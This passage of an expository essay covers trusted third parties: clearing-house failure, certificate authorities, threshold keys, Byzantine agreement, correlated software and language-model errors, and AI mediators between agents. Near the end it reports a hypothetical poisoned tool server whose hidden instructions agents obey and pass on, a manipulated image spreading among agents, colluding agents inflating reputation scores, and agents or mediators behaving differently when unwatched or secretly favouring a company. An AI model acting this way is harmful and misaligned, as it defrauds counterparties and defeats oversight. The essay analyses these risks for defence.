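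In 2012 American regulators designated eight financial firms that run payment, settlement or clearing systems as systemically important, including five clearing houses. These firms face stricter supervision, but they can also hold accounts at the Federal Reserve and, in "unusual or exigent circumstances", borrow from it if they can't get credit elsewhere. The Bank of England opened its lending facilities to clearing houses in 2014.

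Central-bank loans are meant for a clearing house that has enough assets but can't sell them in time to make its payments. The loans don't cover losses, but a clearing house that expects one may be tempted to keep less cash of its own. A central bank would struggle to make a convincing threat to refuse the loan, because refusing could make a sound clearing house default on its members.

Resolution punishes a firm's owners without closing its service. A public authority takes control of the failing firm, keeps its essential work going and makes the owners and some creditors bear the losses. In the earlier formula, V goes to zero for the owners, but customers don't have to move. This is stricter than the treatment of Symantec, whose owners were paid when its customers moved to a new operator.

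Resolving a clearing house takes money, and by then it may have used up its default waterfall. In April 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published a standard on what resources authorities should have ready to resolve clearing houses that matter to more than one country. The options include bonds that the authority can write off, insurance, a dedicated fund, further cash calls on members and smaller payments to traders who have made gains. National authorities choose the mix and the amount.

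In the earlier waterfall example, a loss of 250 left 45 uncovered after the extra call on members. If the clearing house had sold 45 worth of such bonds beforehand, the bondholders would have lost their money and the traders would have been paid in full. Investors would also demand more interest from a clearing house they thought careless, so its owners would have a reason to be careful every year. Cash calls are cheaper to arrange but rely on members that may themselves be struggling. No authority appears to have tried any of this on a large clearing house yet.

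### Does more of the owners' capital help?

Owners can also lose money without any closure. If a failure costs them capital of k as well as the risk of losing the business, care pays when

d(qV + k) ≥ c.

With q at 0.2 and the other figures unchanged, that requires k to be at least 20. Putting enough of the owners' own money at risk can therefore make up for a weak threat of closure. At Nasdaq Clearing in 2018, the owner's first layer of capital was €7 million, about 6% of the loss.

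In a 2019 working paper, the economist Wenqian Huang of the Bank for International Settlements modelled a profit-seeking clearing house. In her model, it gains from low margins because they attract trading and bring in fees, but a clearing house with more capital has more to lose from a default and so requires more collateral. Her data fit the model: 1% more capital was associated with about 0.6% more required collateral. The following year, she and Előd Takáts found that margin fell short of losses less often or by less at clearing houses with more of their own money in the default waterfall.

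These are correlations, so cautious managers may simply choose both more capital and higher margins. Higher margins also aren't always better, since they make trading more expensive. But the results agree with the evidence from Paris, where the shareholders seemed to favour caution until their money was nearly gone.

Clearing houses object that members should bear most of the losses because they bring in the risky trades. A bank whose own contribution is at stake will also watch the other members and bid seriously when a failed member's positions are auctioned. These are good reasons not to make the owners pay for everything, but they don't justify keeping the owners' share as small as it usually is. EU law now requires a clearing house to hold a second layer of its own money, worth between 10% and 25% of its required capital, and to use it before calling for extra money from members.

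### When the judge has something to gain

So far the supervisor has cared only about harm and cost. In practice it may also compete with the firms it judges, or depend on them as auditors depend on the clients who pay them.

Google decides which certificate authorities Chrome trusts, and it also runs one, Google Trust Services. It announced that business in January 2017, the same month it began investigating Symantec. Grindal and colleagues name Google's authority as a supplier to Cloudflare and the web-hosting software company cPanel. So they can't be quite right when they defend browser makers by saying that these companies "do not participate in the CA market" and gain nothing economically from unfair exclusions.

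Even so, Google had little financial motive to remove Symantec. At the time, Google Trust Services mainly served Google's own sites, and most of Symantec's business went to DigiCert. Grindal and colleagues cite an estimate that the commercial certificate market was worth $160 million in 2023, which is tiny for Google. Browser makers also lose users if they block too many sites. Google would lose much more if people didn't trust the web than it could earn by selling certificates.

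Public disclosure is one safeguard. Certificate authorities publish reports of their failures, and Google publicly explained each of its decisions. Companies can also set Chrome to keep trusting a removed authority on their own computers. The industry's joint forum can't change its common rules without a majority of the browser makers and two thirds of the voting authorities.

But that vote does little to restrain browser makers. In 2019 Google proposed limiting certificate lifetimes to about 13 months. All seven browser makers that took part supported the proposal, but it failed because only 35% of the authorities did. Apple imposed the limit anyway, and Mozilla and Google followed.

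Having several independent root programs protects against a lenient program better than against an unfair one. Websites want their certificates to work in every browser, so an authority has to satisfy the strictest program, and rejection by Chrome alone could ruin it. Leniency would be the problem if Google's own authority failed badly. If Firefox removed it, Google's sites could stop working in Firefox, and many users would probably switch to Chrome.

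At clearing houses the conflict is usually about margin, the collateral that members must post. Members sit on the committees that advise on how much to require. Each wants low margins on its own trades but high margins on everyone else's, because it shares the losses if another member fails. This can produce sensible rules when members hold different positions, but it works badly when the most influential members have made the same bet, as in Paris in 1974.

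EU rules try to balance these interests. A clearing house's risk committee must include members, their clients and independent directors, with no group in the majority. At least a third of the board must also be independent. The committee only advises, so a board that wants more trading fees can overrule it, but the board must tell the supervisor. Independent directors have no trades to protect, but they may know much less about the products than the bankers they sit with.

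## Dividing trust among several parties

A clearing house with independent directors is still one firm that can fail. The main remedy for a single point of failure is to require several parties to agree, so that none can act alone. This works well against one thief or one careless employee, but much less well if the parties run the same software, answer to the same government or tend to make the same mistakes.

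### Keys that need several holders

With a threshold signature, any t of n key-holders can sign together, but fewer than t cannot. The method relies on secret sharing, which is easiest to understand when any two of three holders are enough.

Suppose the key is 7, and a straight line starts at 7 with a random slope, say 5. The line's heights after one, two and three steps are 12, 17 and 22, and each holder gets one of these numbers. Any two holders can draw the line and follow it back to 7, but one holder can't, because lines with different starting points all pass through that holder's point. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a share gives no hint of the key's size. A parabola replaces the line when three holders are needed to recover the key.

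In a threshold signature, each holder uses a share of the key to make part of the signature, and any t parts combine into a complete one, so nobody has to reassemble the key. If several organisations had held shares of DigiNotar's keys, the intruder would have had to break into t of them. Sharing wouldn't have protected eMudhra's weak keys, because anyone could guess the number 4 without having a share.

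Suppose each of three holders has a 1% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 1% chance of losing his share.

| Holders needed | Chance that corrupt holders can sign alone | Chance that too few shares are left to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of cryptographers, split the key for decrypting votes in its 2025 election among three trustees. It required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, and the association had to cancel the election. It then changed the requirement to two of the three parts, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results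 After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). The association can now decrypt the votes if one trustee loses a part, but two dishonest trustees could also read them.

### Agreement when some members lie

A group has more trouble agreeing on what to sign if a member can tell different people different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat. One of the three may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and must obey the commander if he is loyal.

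The commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 reasons the same way and retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

Adding a fourth general solves this. The three lieutenants tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. If one of them lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the liar, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same answer. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to cope with f liars.

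Digital signatures stop one member from misquoting another. With them, 2f + 1 members are enough to tolerate f faulty ones, according to Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. But that result assumes that members can tell when someone has failed to reply, and on the internet they can't distinguish a slow member from a failed one.

The group must then be able to decide after n − f replies, because f members may never answer. The silent members may be honest but slow, so f of the replies may still be lies. For the honest replies to outnumber the lies,

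n − 2f > f, so n ≥ 3f + 1.

With one liar among four members, the group decides after three replies, at least two of which are honest. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) described an algorithm for this setting that was fast enough for practical use.

The proof holds only if no more than f members are faulty, and the algorithm can't ensure that. The blog post *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2015) quotes a passage in which Castro and Liskov acknowledged that their method can't hide a software error that occurs in every copy.

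### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose three parties each fail with probability p = 1%, independently of one another. The chance that two or more fail together is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.03%.

Now suppose a tenth of each party's failures come from one shared cause, such as a bad update that all three install. The shared cause disables all three with probability 0.1%. Each party also fails on its own with a probability of about 0.9%, and these separate failures add roughly 0.024% to the chance that the whole arrangement fails. The total is about 0.12%, four times the figure for independent parties, and the shared cause accounts for about four fifths of it.

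Adding parties helps little when they share a cause of failure. Going from three parties to five, where three of the five must fail to cause harm, reduces the risk from 0.03% to 0.001% if the parties are independent, but only from 0.12% to 0.10% with the shared cause. Keeping three parties and halving the probability of the shared cause would reduce the risk more, to about 0.08%.

These calculations are simple if we know how large the shared cause is, but for rare failures there is seldom enough data to measure it. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail.

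### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers had hoped that if separate people wrote versions of the same program, the versions would fail independently and could vote on the output. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

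Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. Given how often each version failed, independent failures would have produced only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Students at different universities made the same errors, so a shared teacher can't be the whole explanation. Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others.

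Voting would still have reduced failures about 19-fold. The average version failed on about 700 of the million tests. The published counts imply that, among three randomly chosen versions, two or more would have failed together on about 37 tests on average. If the versions had failed independently, that number would have been about one.

The programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs. Advocates of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that small differences in how teams develop software wouldn't do much to prevent shared failures.

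The method was expensive because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that AI can write code cheaply. AI-written versions are less likely to fail independently if the models that wrote them tend to make the same mistakes.

### Language models that make the same mistake

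In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two large sets of multiple-choice results, one from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and one from Stanford's Helm project.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
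| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and the models' errors were correlated there too.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about seven percentage points in the Hugging Face data and two in Helm. Models with the same basic design or of similar size also agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for the other factors they had data on. A group of the best models from several companies may therefore be less diverse than it appears.

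Although the models agree much more often than random guessing would predict, this doesn't prove that they learned their mistakes from the same source. A question may have one tempting wrong answer and two silly ones, and people who had never met would often pick the tempting one too. But a majority vote fails whenever most of the models pick the same wrong answer, whatever the reason.

Shared errors also weaken one model's checks on another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, shared mistakes counted as correct. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the grading model.

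*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. If the models had been guessing, about 23% of them would have given the most popular wrong answer. The actual share varied widely, and on some questions all 37 gave the same wrong answer.

Newer models still have this problem. In October 2026, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. That comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because choosing the best model requires knowing the scores. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time but erred independently,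 their majority would be right about 95% of the time.

### Checking a website from several places

Certificate authorities now have to divide one part of their work. Before issuing a certificate, an authority can ask the applicant to put a secret code on the website and then fetch it over an unencrypted connection. Attackers can exploit the way networks find each other:

1. The attacker's network announces that it is the route to the website's numerical addresses.
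2. Networks close to the attacker believe this and send him the website's traffic.
3. He applies for a certificate, and the authority's request for the code reaches his server.
4. His server returns the right code, and the authority issues him a valid certificate for a website he doesn't own.

Attackers have obtained certificates this way and used them to impersonate real websites, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024). Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules through the Forum. All 22 authorities and all the browser makers that voted supported checks from several locations.

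These checks work because networks far from the attacker usually still reach the real site. Since September 2025, authorities have had to refuse certificates that fail the new checks. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the minimum rose to four remote locations in June 2026 and rises to five on 15 December. The locations must be at least 500 kilometres apart. One location may disagree with the authority's main check if there are five or fewer, and two may disagree if there are six or more.

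Birge-Lee, Brown and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit in *A Framework to Evaluate MPIC Security using Real-World BGP Announcements*. They launched nearly 1,500 such attacks on internet addresses they controlled and recorded which of 106 cloud locations connected to the attacker's server. For the median victim, the best single location stopped 53% of attackers. The best sets of five locations, with one allowed to disagree, stopped at least 89%. That rose to at least 92% if a well-placed main location also had to agree.

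They also tested two systems already in use. Let's Encrypt's system used a main location and four others, one of which could disagree, and stopped 82%. Cloudflare's required all eight locations to agree and stopped 97%.

Distance alone didn't make locations independent. Google's cloud usually did worst, probably because it keeps traffic inside its own network for as long as possible, so distant locations end up using similar routes. Most of the best sets had clusters of three locations rather than being spread as widely as possible. Suppose there are six locations and two may disagree. An attacker can ignore a whole region if three regions have two locations each, but has to fool at least one location in each region if two regions have three each.

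All the test attackers and victims were at one hosting company, so the percentages could differ for other networks. The method also doesn't stop an attacker who announces a smaller block of addresses. Networks use the more specific route, so traffic from every location may go to the attacker. Signed records of which network may announce which addresses can block many of these attacks, but in May 2025 only about 56% of address blocks had them.

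Multi-location checks gather evidence from several places, but a single certificate authority still decides whether to sign. That authority can sign a false certificate, as happened at DigiNotar. Certificate Transparency involves other parties, but its logs don't check whether a certificate is true.

### What division costs

Several parties need time to reach agreement. Lamport and colleagues' method for unsigned messages needs nine messages to pass on one order among four generals, 156 among seven and 3,609 among ten. Later algorithms need far fewer, but members still have to wait for one another. If three people each independently answer within an hour 90% of the time, all three do so only 73% of the time. At least two do so 97% of the time, so a group that needs only two answers can be faster than one person.

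Dividing a service can also make it less valuable. Duffie and Zhu showed that when several clearing houses split the work, traders can net fewer of their trades and so have more at risk if somebody fails.

Dividing trust also makes responsibility less clear. Suppose a checker who reads a document carefully misses a fault 10% of the time. If three such checkers read it independently, all three miss the fault only 0.1% of the time. But if each reads only half the documents, because two others will also sign, each misses 55% of faults and all three miss about 17%, which is more than one careful checker would miss. Sectigo, for example, cross-signed eMudhra's weak keys without checking the numbers again.

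Requiring more members of a group to agree makes it harder to corrupt but easier to block. If all three members must agree, a government or a blackmailer can block every decision by controlling one of them. If any two can act, blocking a decision takes control of two, though a court order may reach both if they are in the same country.

Stopping is sometimes the right response to a disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system around Gothenburg that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, the system that controlled the slats and flaps disconnected itself if its two programs disagreed for too long, and the crew could land safely without it. A clearing house can't stop paying in the middle of the day as safely, because its members need the money to make their own payments.

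### Standby replacements and the freedom to leave

A standby replacement is usually simpler than a quorum, because only one party works at a time. If the main party is down 1% of the time and the standby fails to start one time in ten, users lose service about 0.1% of the time, plus the time it takes to switch. Someone also has to decide to switch, which CME didn't do when its cooling failed.

| Remedy | If the third party stops | If it secretly lies or steals |
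|---|---|---|
| Agreement among several | work continues if enough members remain | honest members can refuse |
| Standby replacement | work resumes after the switch | no protection until somebody notices |
| Freedom to leave | users move one by one | no protection until somebody notices |

A standby needs up-to-date records and, for a certificate authority, access to the keys. The Baseline Requirements require authorities to store key material at a second site and test their recovery plans every year. These rules help after a fire, but not if a thief has copied the keys, because the second site holds the same keys.

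When users can leave easily, a third party has a reason to be careful every day, which a standby under the same owner does not provide. Switching certificate authorities is becoming easier because certificates expire sooner. Their maximum lifetime fell from 398 to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in 2027 and 47 in 2029. A website that renews automatically every few weeks can get its next certificate from a different authority with little extra work. Authorities also need a tested plan for revoking large numbers of certificates at once.

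Leaving a custodian is much less useful during a run, when the last clients out may get nothing. Leaving a certificate authority doesn't protect a website from it, because the old authority can still forge the site's identity.

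## AI systems as central mediators between agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps, such as comparing suppliers, placing an order and paying. Companies and consumers are beginning to use these agents to deal with one another, and an agent often knows nothing about the other side. Some researchers want to put another AI system between them as a mediator. It could recommend what each side should do, compare their secrets without revealing them, or check that both have agreed to the same thing. The mediator would be a trusted third party, and it would share many of the weaknesses of older ones.

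### What agents already use

An agent might rely on a stranger because it has direct knowledge of him, because a third party vouches for him, or because he has behaved well so far. Which of these is possible depends on where the agent works. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. Inside one company, the same people control every agent. On a shared platform, different companies accept common rules. On the open internet, there may be no common rules and nobody to vouch for anyone. Good behaviour is poor evidence there, since a dishonest agent can behave well until a lot of money is at stake. The report therefore advises companies to assume that any agent they meet on the open internet may be hostile.

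Some shared services for agents are already running. MCP, a standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, connects agents to outside tools and data. A2A, which Google published in April 2025, connects agents to one another. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of companies had announced support for MCP, and that both standards were easy to attack in the paper's own experiments. Whoever runs a popular server or directory for one of these standards is a third party, though the standard itself is not.

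Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026. It lets customers of two banks have an agent buy things for them, and the shop and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time. Public registries such as a2aregistry.org list agents so that others can find them. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing, and a human arbitrator checks its decisions.

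Reputation scores for agents are less advanced. Researchers at MIT are building a registry that would score agents on accuracy, punctuality and past incidents. Reid and colleagues warn that the scores would come from agents' reports about one another, so a group of agents could inflate its own scores or ruin a rival's. AI systems are also writing more of the tools that agents find in such directories. Reid and colleagues cite research by Britain's AI Security Institute in which signs of AI authorship on MCP servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

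### A clearing house for agents

None of these services checks whether two agents mean the same thing by a deal. *Trust at Machine Speed*, an undated draft essay by Chiu, gives the example of a laboratory's agent that orders 500 units of a chemical at $12 each. The seller's agent confirms "the order" but has matched it to a catalogue entry with a slightly different purity. The two agents then settle delivery and payment, and both logs show agreement at every step. Nobody notices the mistake until the wrong chemical arrives or has spoiled an experiment.

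Chiu wants a clearing house for agents, modelled on the one that London's bank clerks began in the 1770s by meeting in a tavern to exchange cheques. When two agents meet, the clearing house would check that each agent's owner has the money and authority the agent claims. While they negotiate, it would look for contradictions and growing misunderstandings. When they settle, it would confirm that both sides have done what they promised, and give them somewhere to complain.

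The essay calls for research and contains no design or test. Chiu admits that nobody yet has a good way to measure how far two agents' understandings have drifted apart. The main job of a derivatives clearing house is to pay the seller if the buyer can't, and it isn't clear who would provide the money for that here.

### A model that keeps secrets

Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. Cryptographers solved this problem decades ago with protocols that need no third party. But these protocols require the question as an exact calculation, and become too expensive if the calculation is large or the question is vague. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose that a language model could act as the third party instead. The millionaires would agree on four things:

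- the model
- the instruction it receives
- the inputs it will accept, here two whole numbers
- the outputs it may give, here only "first" or "second"

The model must be good enough at the task, keep nothing afterwards, and release information only by the agreed route, which the users can verify. Shumailov and colleagues have messier questions in mind than the millionaires' problem. For example, two research groups could submit descriptions of their unpublished projects and learn only whether they are competing, or a regulator could find out whether a company stores passwords unsafely without seeing its code.

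A one-word answer limits what a user can learn from one question, but not from many. If one millionaire keeps submitting his true fortune and the other keeps changing hers, she can halve the range of possible values each time. For the 32-bit numbers in the example, she would know his exact fortune after 32 questions. A model with no memory of earlier questions can't detect the repetition, so something outside the model has to count her questions.

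The same arrangement could work for a negotiation. A buyer tells the model in confidence that he would pay up to $100, and the seller tells it that she would accept as little as $80. The model then proposes $90. If the limits don't overlap, it reports only that no deal is possible and erases both limits. A language model could also handle conditions that are hard to write as a formula, such as a later delivery date if the port is on strike. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system could also commit itself to erasing a secret, whereas people can't reliably forget one on request.

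The price can still reveal a secret limit. If the buyer knows that the model splits the difference, he can work out from the $90 price and his own limit of $100 that the seller's limit was $80. He also has a reason to lie, because by claiming a limit of $90 he would pay only $85. If the seller also lies and claims that she needs $95, the model reports that no deal is possible, although both would have gained from one.

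Shumailov and colleagues tested whether a model could do this kind of work by having Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash check solutions to a puzzle. Each solution coloured the points of a network, and the model had to determine whether any two connected points shared a colour. Across a thousand random networks, it was right 35% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Of the solutions it approved, 83% were correct, but it approved only 14% of the correct ones. The model is now old, and ordinary software is better at exact problems like this one, so the test is weak evidence about newer models or vaguer questions.

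There is also no standard for who should run the model. Shumailov and colleagues suggest a neutral host and special chips that keep a program's data from the machine's owner and sign a statement of which software is running. They accept that this replaces one trusted third party with another, but argue that users would rely on the system's design instead of someone's discretion. That is an improvement if the design works, but users still depend on the chip maker, whose signed statement serves much the same purpose as a certificate.

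### The Technion proposal, step by step

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, would intervene before any agents meet. The two researchers, from the Technion in Israel, want to mediate the choice of agents, because a company that sends a tougher or better-equipped agent can leave everybody worse off. The method has four steps:

1. List the agents that each side could send.
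2. Estimate what each side would earn from every combination.
3. Find the Nash equilibrium, the combination that self-interested companies would end up with.
4. If another combination has a higher total, change the choices through a ban, a payment or a recommendation.

In their example, two companies, player 1 and player 2, bargain over a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. Player 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens its bargaining position. Each pair of numbers gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

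| | Player 1 strong | Player 1 cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 strong | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Player 2 cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Player 2 strong with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Player 2 cheap with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Player 1 always earns more with the cheap model, and player 2 always earns most with the cheap model and the tool, so they end up with 3.90 each, or 7.80 in total. Both would have earned more if they had both used strong models and no tool. If a mediator bans the tool, both still pick the cheap model, but the total rises to 8.47. Player 1 gets the whole gain, while player 2 drops from 3.90 to 3.85 and would have reason to object.

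Madmon and Tennenholtz then applied the method to recorded bargaining sessions between language models. Alice and Bob each choose one of 13 models, and the payoffs are averages over many bargaining situations. Without a mediator, Alice picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob picks Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their combined payoff is about 0.073 on the data's scale.

If the platform lets the two sides choose only from Google's Gemini models, excluding one outdated version, their total rises by about 11.26%. If it instead keeps all 13 models available, recommends a pair and gives each side a voucher when both follow the recommendation, the total rises by about 29.6%. The vouchers would cost about a tenth of the original total, or a third of the gain.

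These gains were calculated without live users. The calculations assume that companies know the payoffs and choose rationally, and they use models that are several generations old. The Gemini result also depends on the platform excluding that one outdated version. If it fails to do so, Alice and Bob can end up with less than they had without a mediator.

The proposal also assumes that the mediator wants the highest total. Elsewhere in the paper, discussing mediators that choose what information to reveal, Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a mediator could have other aims and that the same mathematics would apply. A platform owned by Google, for instance, would have its own reason to allow only Gemini models.

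### What the risk reports say about central failures

Hammond and colleagues worry more about the models that agents run on than about any mediator. Few companies can afford to build the best models, so many agents probably run on a small number of them. Those models are critical points in the network, and agents that share one also share its faults, biases and security holes. A developer's update could accidentally disconnect a vast number of agents at once. Hammond and colleagues suggest using a variety of models, releasing updates gradually and watching for agents that all start to behave alike.

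They also describe research by Gu and colleagues in which one manipulated image spread through up to a million simulated agents, each passing it on in ordinary conversation. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of affected agents doubles at every step, 14 steps are enough to reach 10,000 agents, while a central mediator with the same fault could reach all of them in one step.

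Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on a shared tool server. An attacker alters a popular tool so that it still returns the right data but adds hidden instructions. Some agents obey the instructions, and others pass them on in their summaries. Within hours, the instructions are running in dozens of companies that have never dealt with one another. Such an attack could affect even a company that had carefully tested its own agents.

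But Reid and colleagues also find that a single company can't see or stop many of the failures that arise between agents. So they recommend shared identity systems and logs, and monitoring of the whole group with automatic pauses. Each of these is a new third party, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that it can itself fail or fall under the control of the agents it is supposed to check.

### A service for 10,000 agents

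A hypothetical service uses a language model rented from an AI company to match buyers' and sellers' agents, then settles their deals. It has 10,000 agents from many companies, and each takes part in two deals a day, worth $200 on average. Since each deal involves two agents, the service handles 10,000 deals a day, worth $2 million. There are almost 50 million possible pairs of agents, so the service saves its users a lot of checking.

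The agents pay or ship goods when they get a message signed by the service, so anyone who stole the signing key could send orders to all of them. Splitting the key among three organisations and requiring any two to sign would protect against the theft of one share. The organisations would probably sign whatever the service's own model produced, though, so a false order from the model would still get through.

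Requiring both agents to sign the terms too would help more. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent restate the terms in a fixed format before committing. A stolen service key would then not be enough to make a deal, and a difference in purity would show up before anyone shipped the chemical.

The service also needs permission to take money from buyers. If it stores their payment details and each of the 10,000 accounts can pay out $5,000, a thief who breaks in can reach $50 million. If buyers send a separate permit for each deal, the thief can reach roughly a day's worth of deals, or $2 million. The service should check each permit again just before settlement. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent, which checked the limit only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit.

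Intruders have targeted central stores of AI software, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face. If the mediation service downloaded its model from Hugging Face and ran it on Nvidia's chips, one company would then be responsible for both the copy of the model and the signed statement of what the chip was running. Users who had agreed to a neutral host could later find that a company with its own interests had bought it.

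### Losses, and who checks

If the service guarantees payment, it needs a fund to cover buyers who don't pay. Suppose buyers fail to pay in 1% of deals, which costs at most $20,000 a day. A fund of $200,000 would cover ten such days without new contributions. But suppose 4,000 of the agents run on the same model, and a fault makes each of them order $200 of goods that its owner refuses to pay for. The service then owes sellers up to $800,000 in one day, four times what the fund holds. A fund based on ordinary days would be too small for this common-cause failure, much as margins based on calm markets were too small in Hong Kong in 1987.

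Having people approve every deal isn't realistic. At three minutes each, 10,000 deals a day would take 500 hours to review, or more than 60 full-time reviewers. Reviewers may also defer to the AI. Hammond and colleagues describe an American missile-defence system that shot down a British plane in Iraq in 2003. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it, and both people on board the plane died. The service could limit human review to its largest deals and leave the rest to auditors.

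An auditor could send the mediator test deals with known right answers. If the mediator secretly favoured one company in 1% of deals, 300 random tests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one unfair result (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The auditor would also need to recognise that result as unfair, and the tests would have to look like ordinary business. Reid and colleagues recommend checking whether an agent behaves differently when it is told that nobody is watching, and an auditor should do the same with a mediator.

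Illinois now requires audits of AI developers. How reliable these audits are depends on who appoints and pays the auditors. If the developers do both, they can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, as the polluting plants in Gujarat could. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund worked well there, but probably far fewer people can audit an advanced AI model than can measure smoke from a chimney. An audit of the developer also wouldn't cover our service, which uses the developer's model with its own instructions and matching rules. Someone would have to check those separately, and if the service chose and paid the auditor, users should trust the result less.

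### Updates, exclusions and shutdowns

A faulty update to the model could affect all 10,000 agents on the same day. If it spoiled one deal in 500, there would be about 20 bad deals a day. If the service first tested the update on 1% of its deals, the test would have to run for about two weeks to have a 95% chance of including a bad deal. Even then, the logs of that deal might look normal, as they did in Chiu's example.

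The service could also fail because of an ordinary software fault at a supplier, as some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools did during Microsoft's outage in November 2026.

A government could order the service to exclude a company, and the service could do so within seconds, since every deal passes through it. That makes it a chokepoint, potentially a more precise one than SWIFT. A bank checks names against a list, but a language model that reads every negotiation could enforce a vague order, such as one to block any deal that might help a certain industry. The model would also make mistakes, and the companies it blocked might never find out why.

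The AI company that supplies the model can cut off the whole service. In August 2026 OpenAI said it intended to withdraw its models from Cursor, a popular programming tool, after SpaceX bought Cursor. The people using those models through Cursor had done nothing to cause this. Our service's users would be in the same position if a competitor of the model's supplier bought the service.

Sometimes the model itself is suspended, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was for 18 days in 2026. If our service depended on one model and lost it for that long, 180,000 deals would have to wait or go elsewhere. The hardest to handle would be those already under way, where the seller has shipped the goods and the buyer hasn't paid. The service could handle these with fixed rules that need no language model, such as paying the seller whenever there is a delivery receipt.

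A standby model from another company would let the service continue, but it might interpret the same contract differently, so the service would have to test it regularly on old deals. Users would also need copies of their own records. Otherwise, a seller with two years of good ratings would lose them when the service closed. If none of this is ready, a supervisor will hesitate to close the service even after a serious failure. In the earlier model of care, this lower chance of closure gives the owner less reason to be careful.

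### How an AI mediator differs from older third parties

An adviser that guarantees nothing can't run out of money. The mediator in the game of Chicken doesn't need money to do its job, and neither does a model that tells two research groups whether their projects overlap. An adviser can still cause losses, but the people who followed its advice bear them, and the adviser can keep operating.

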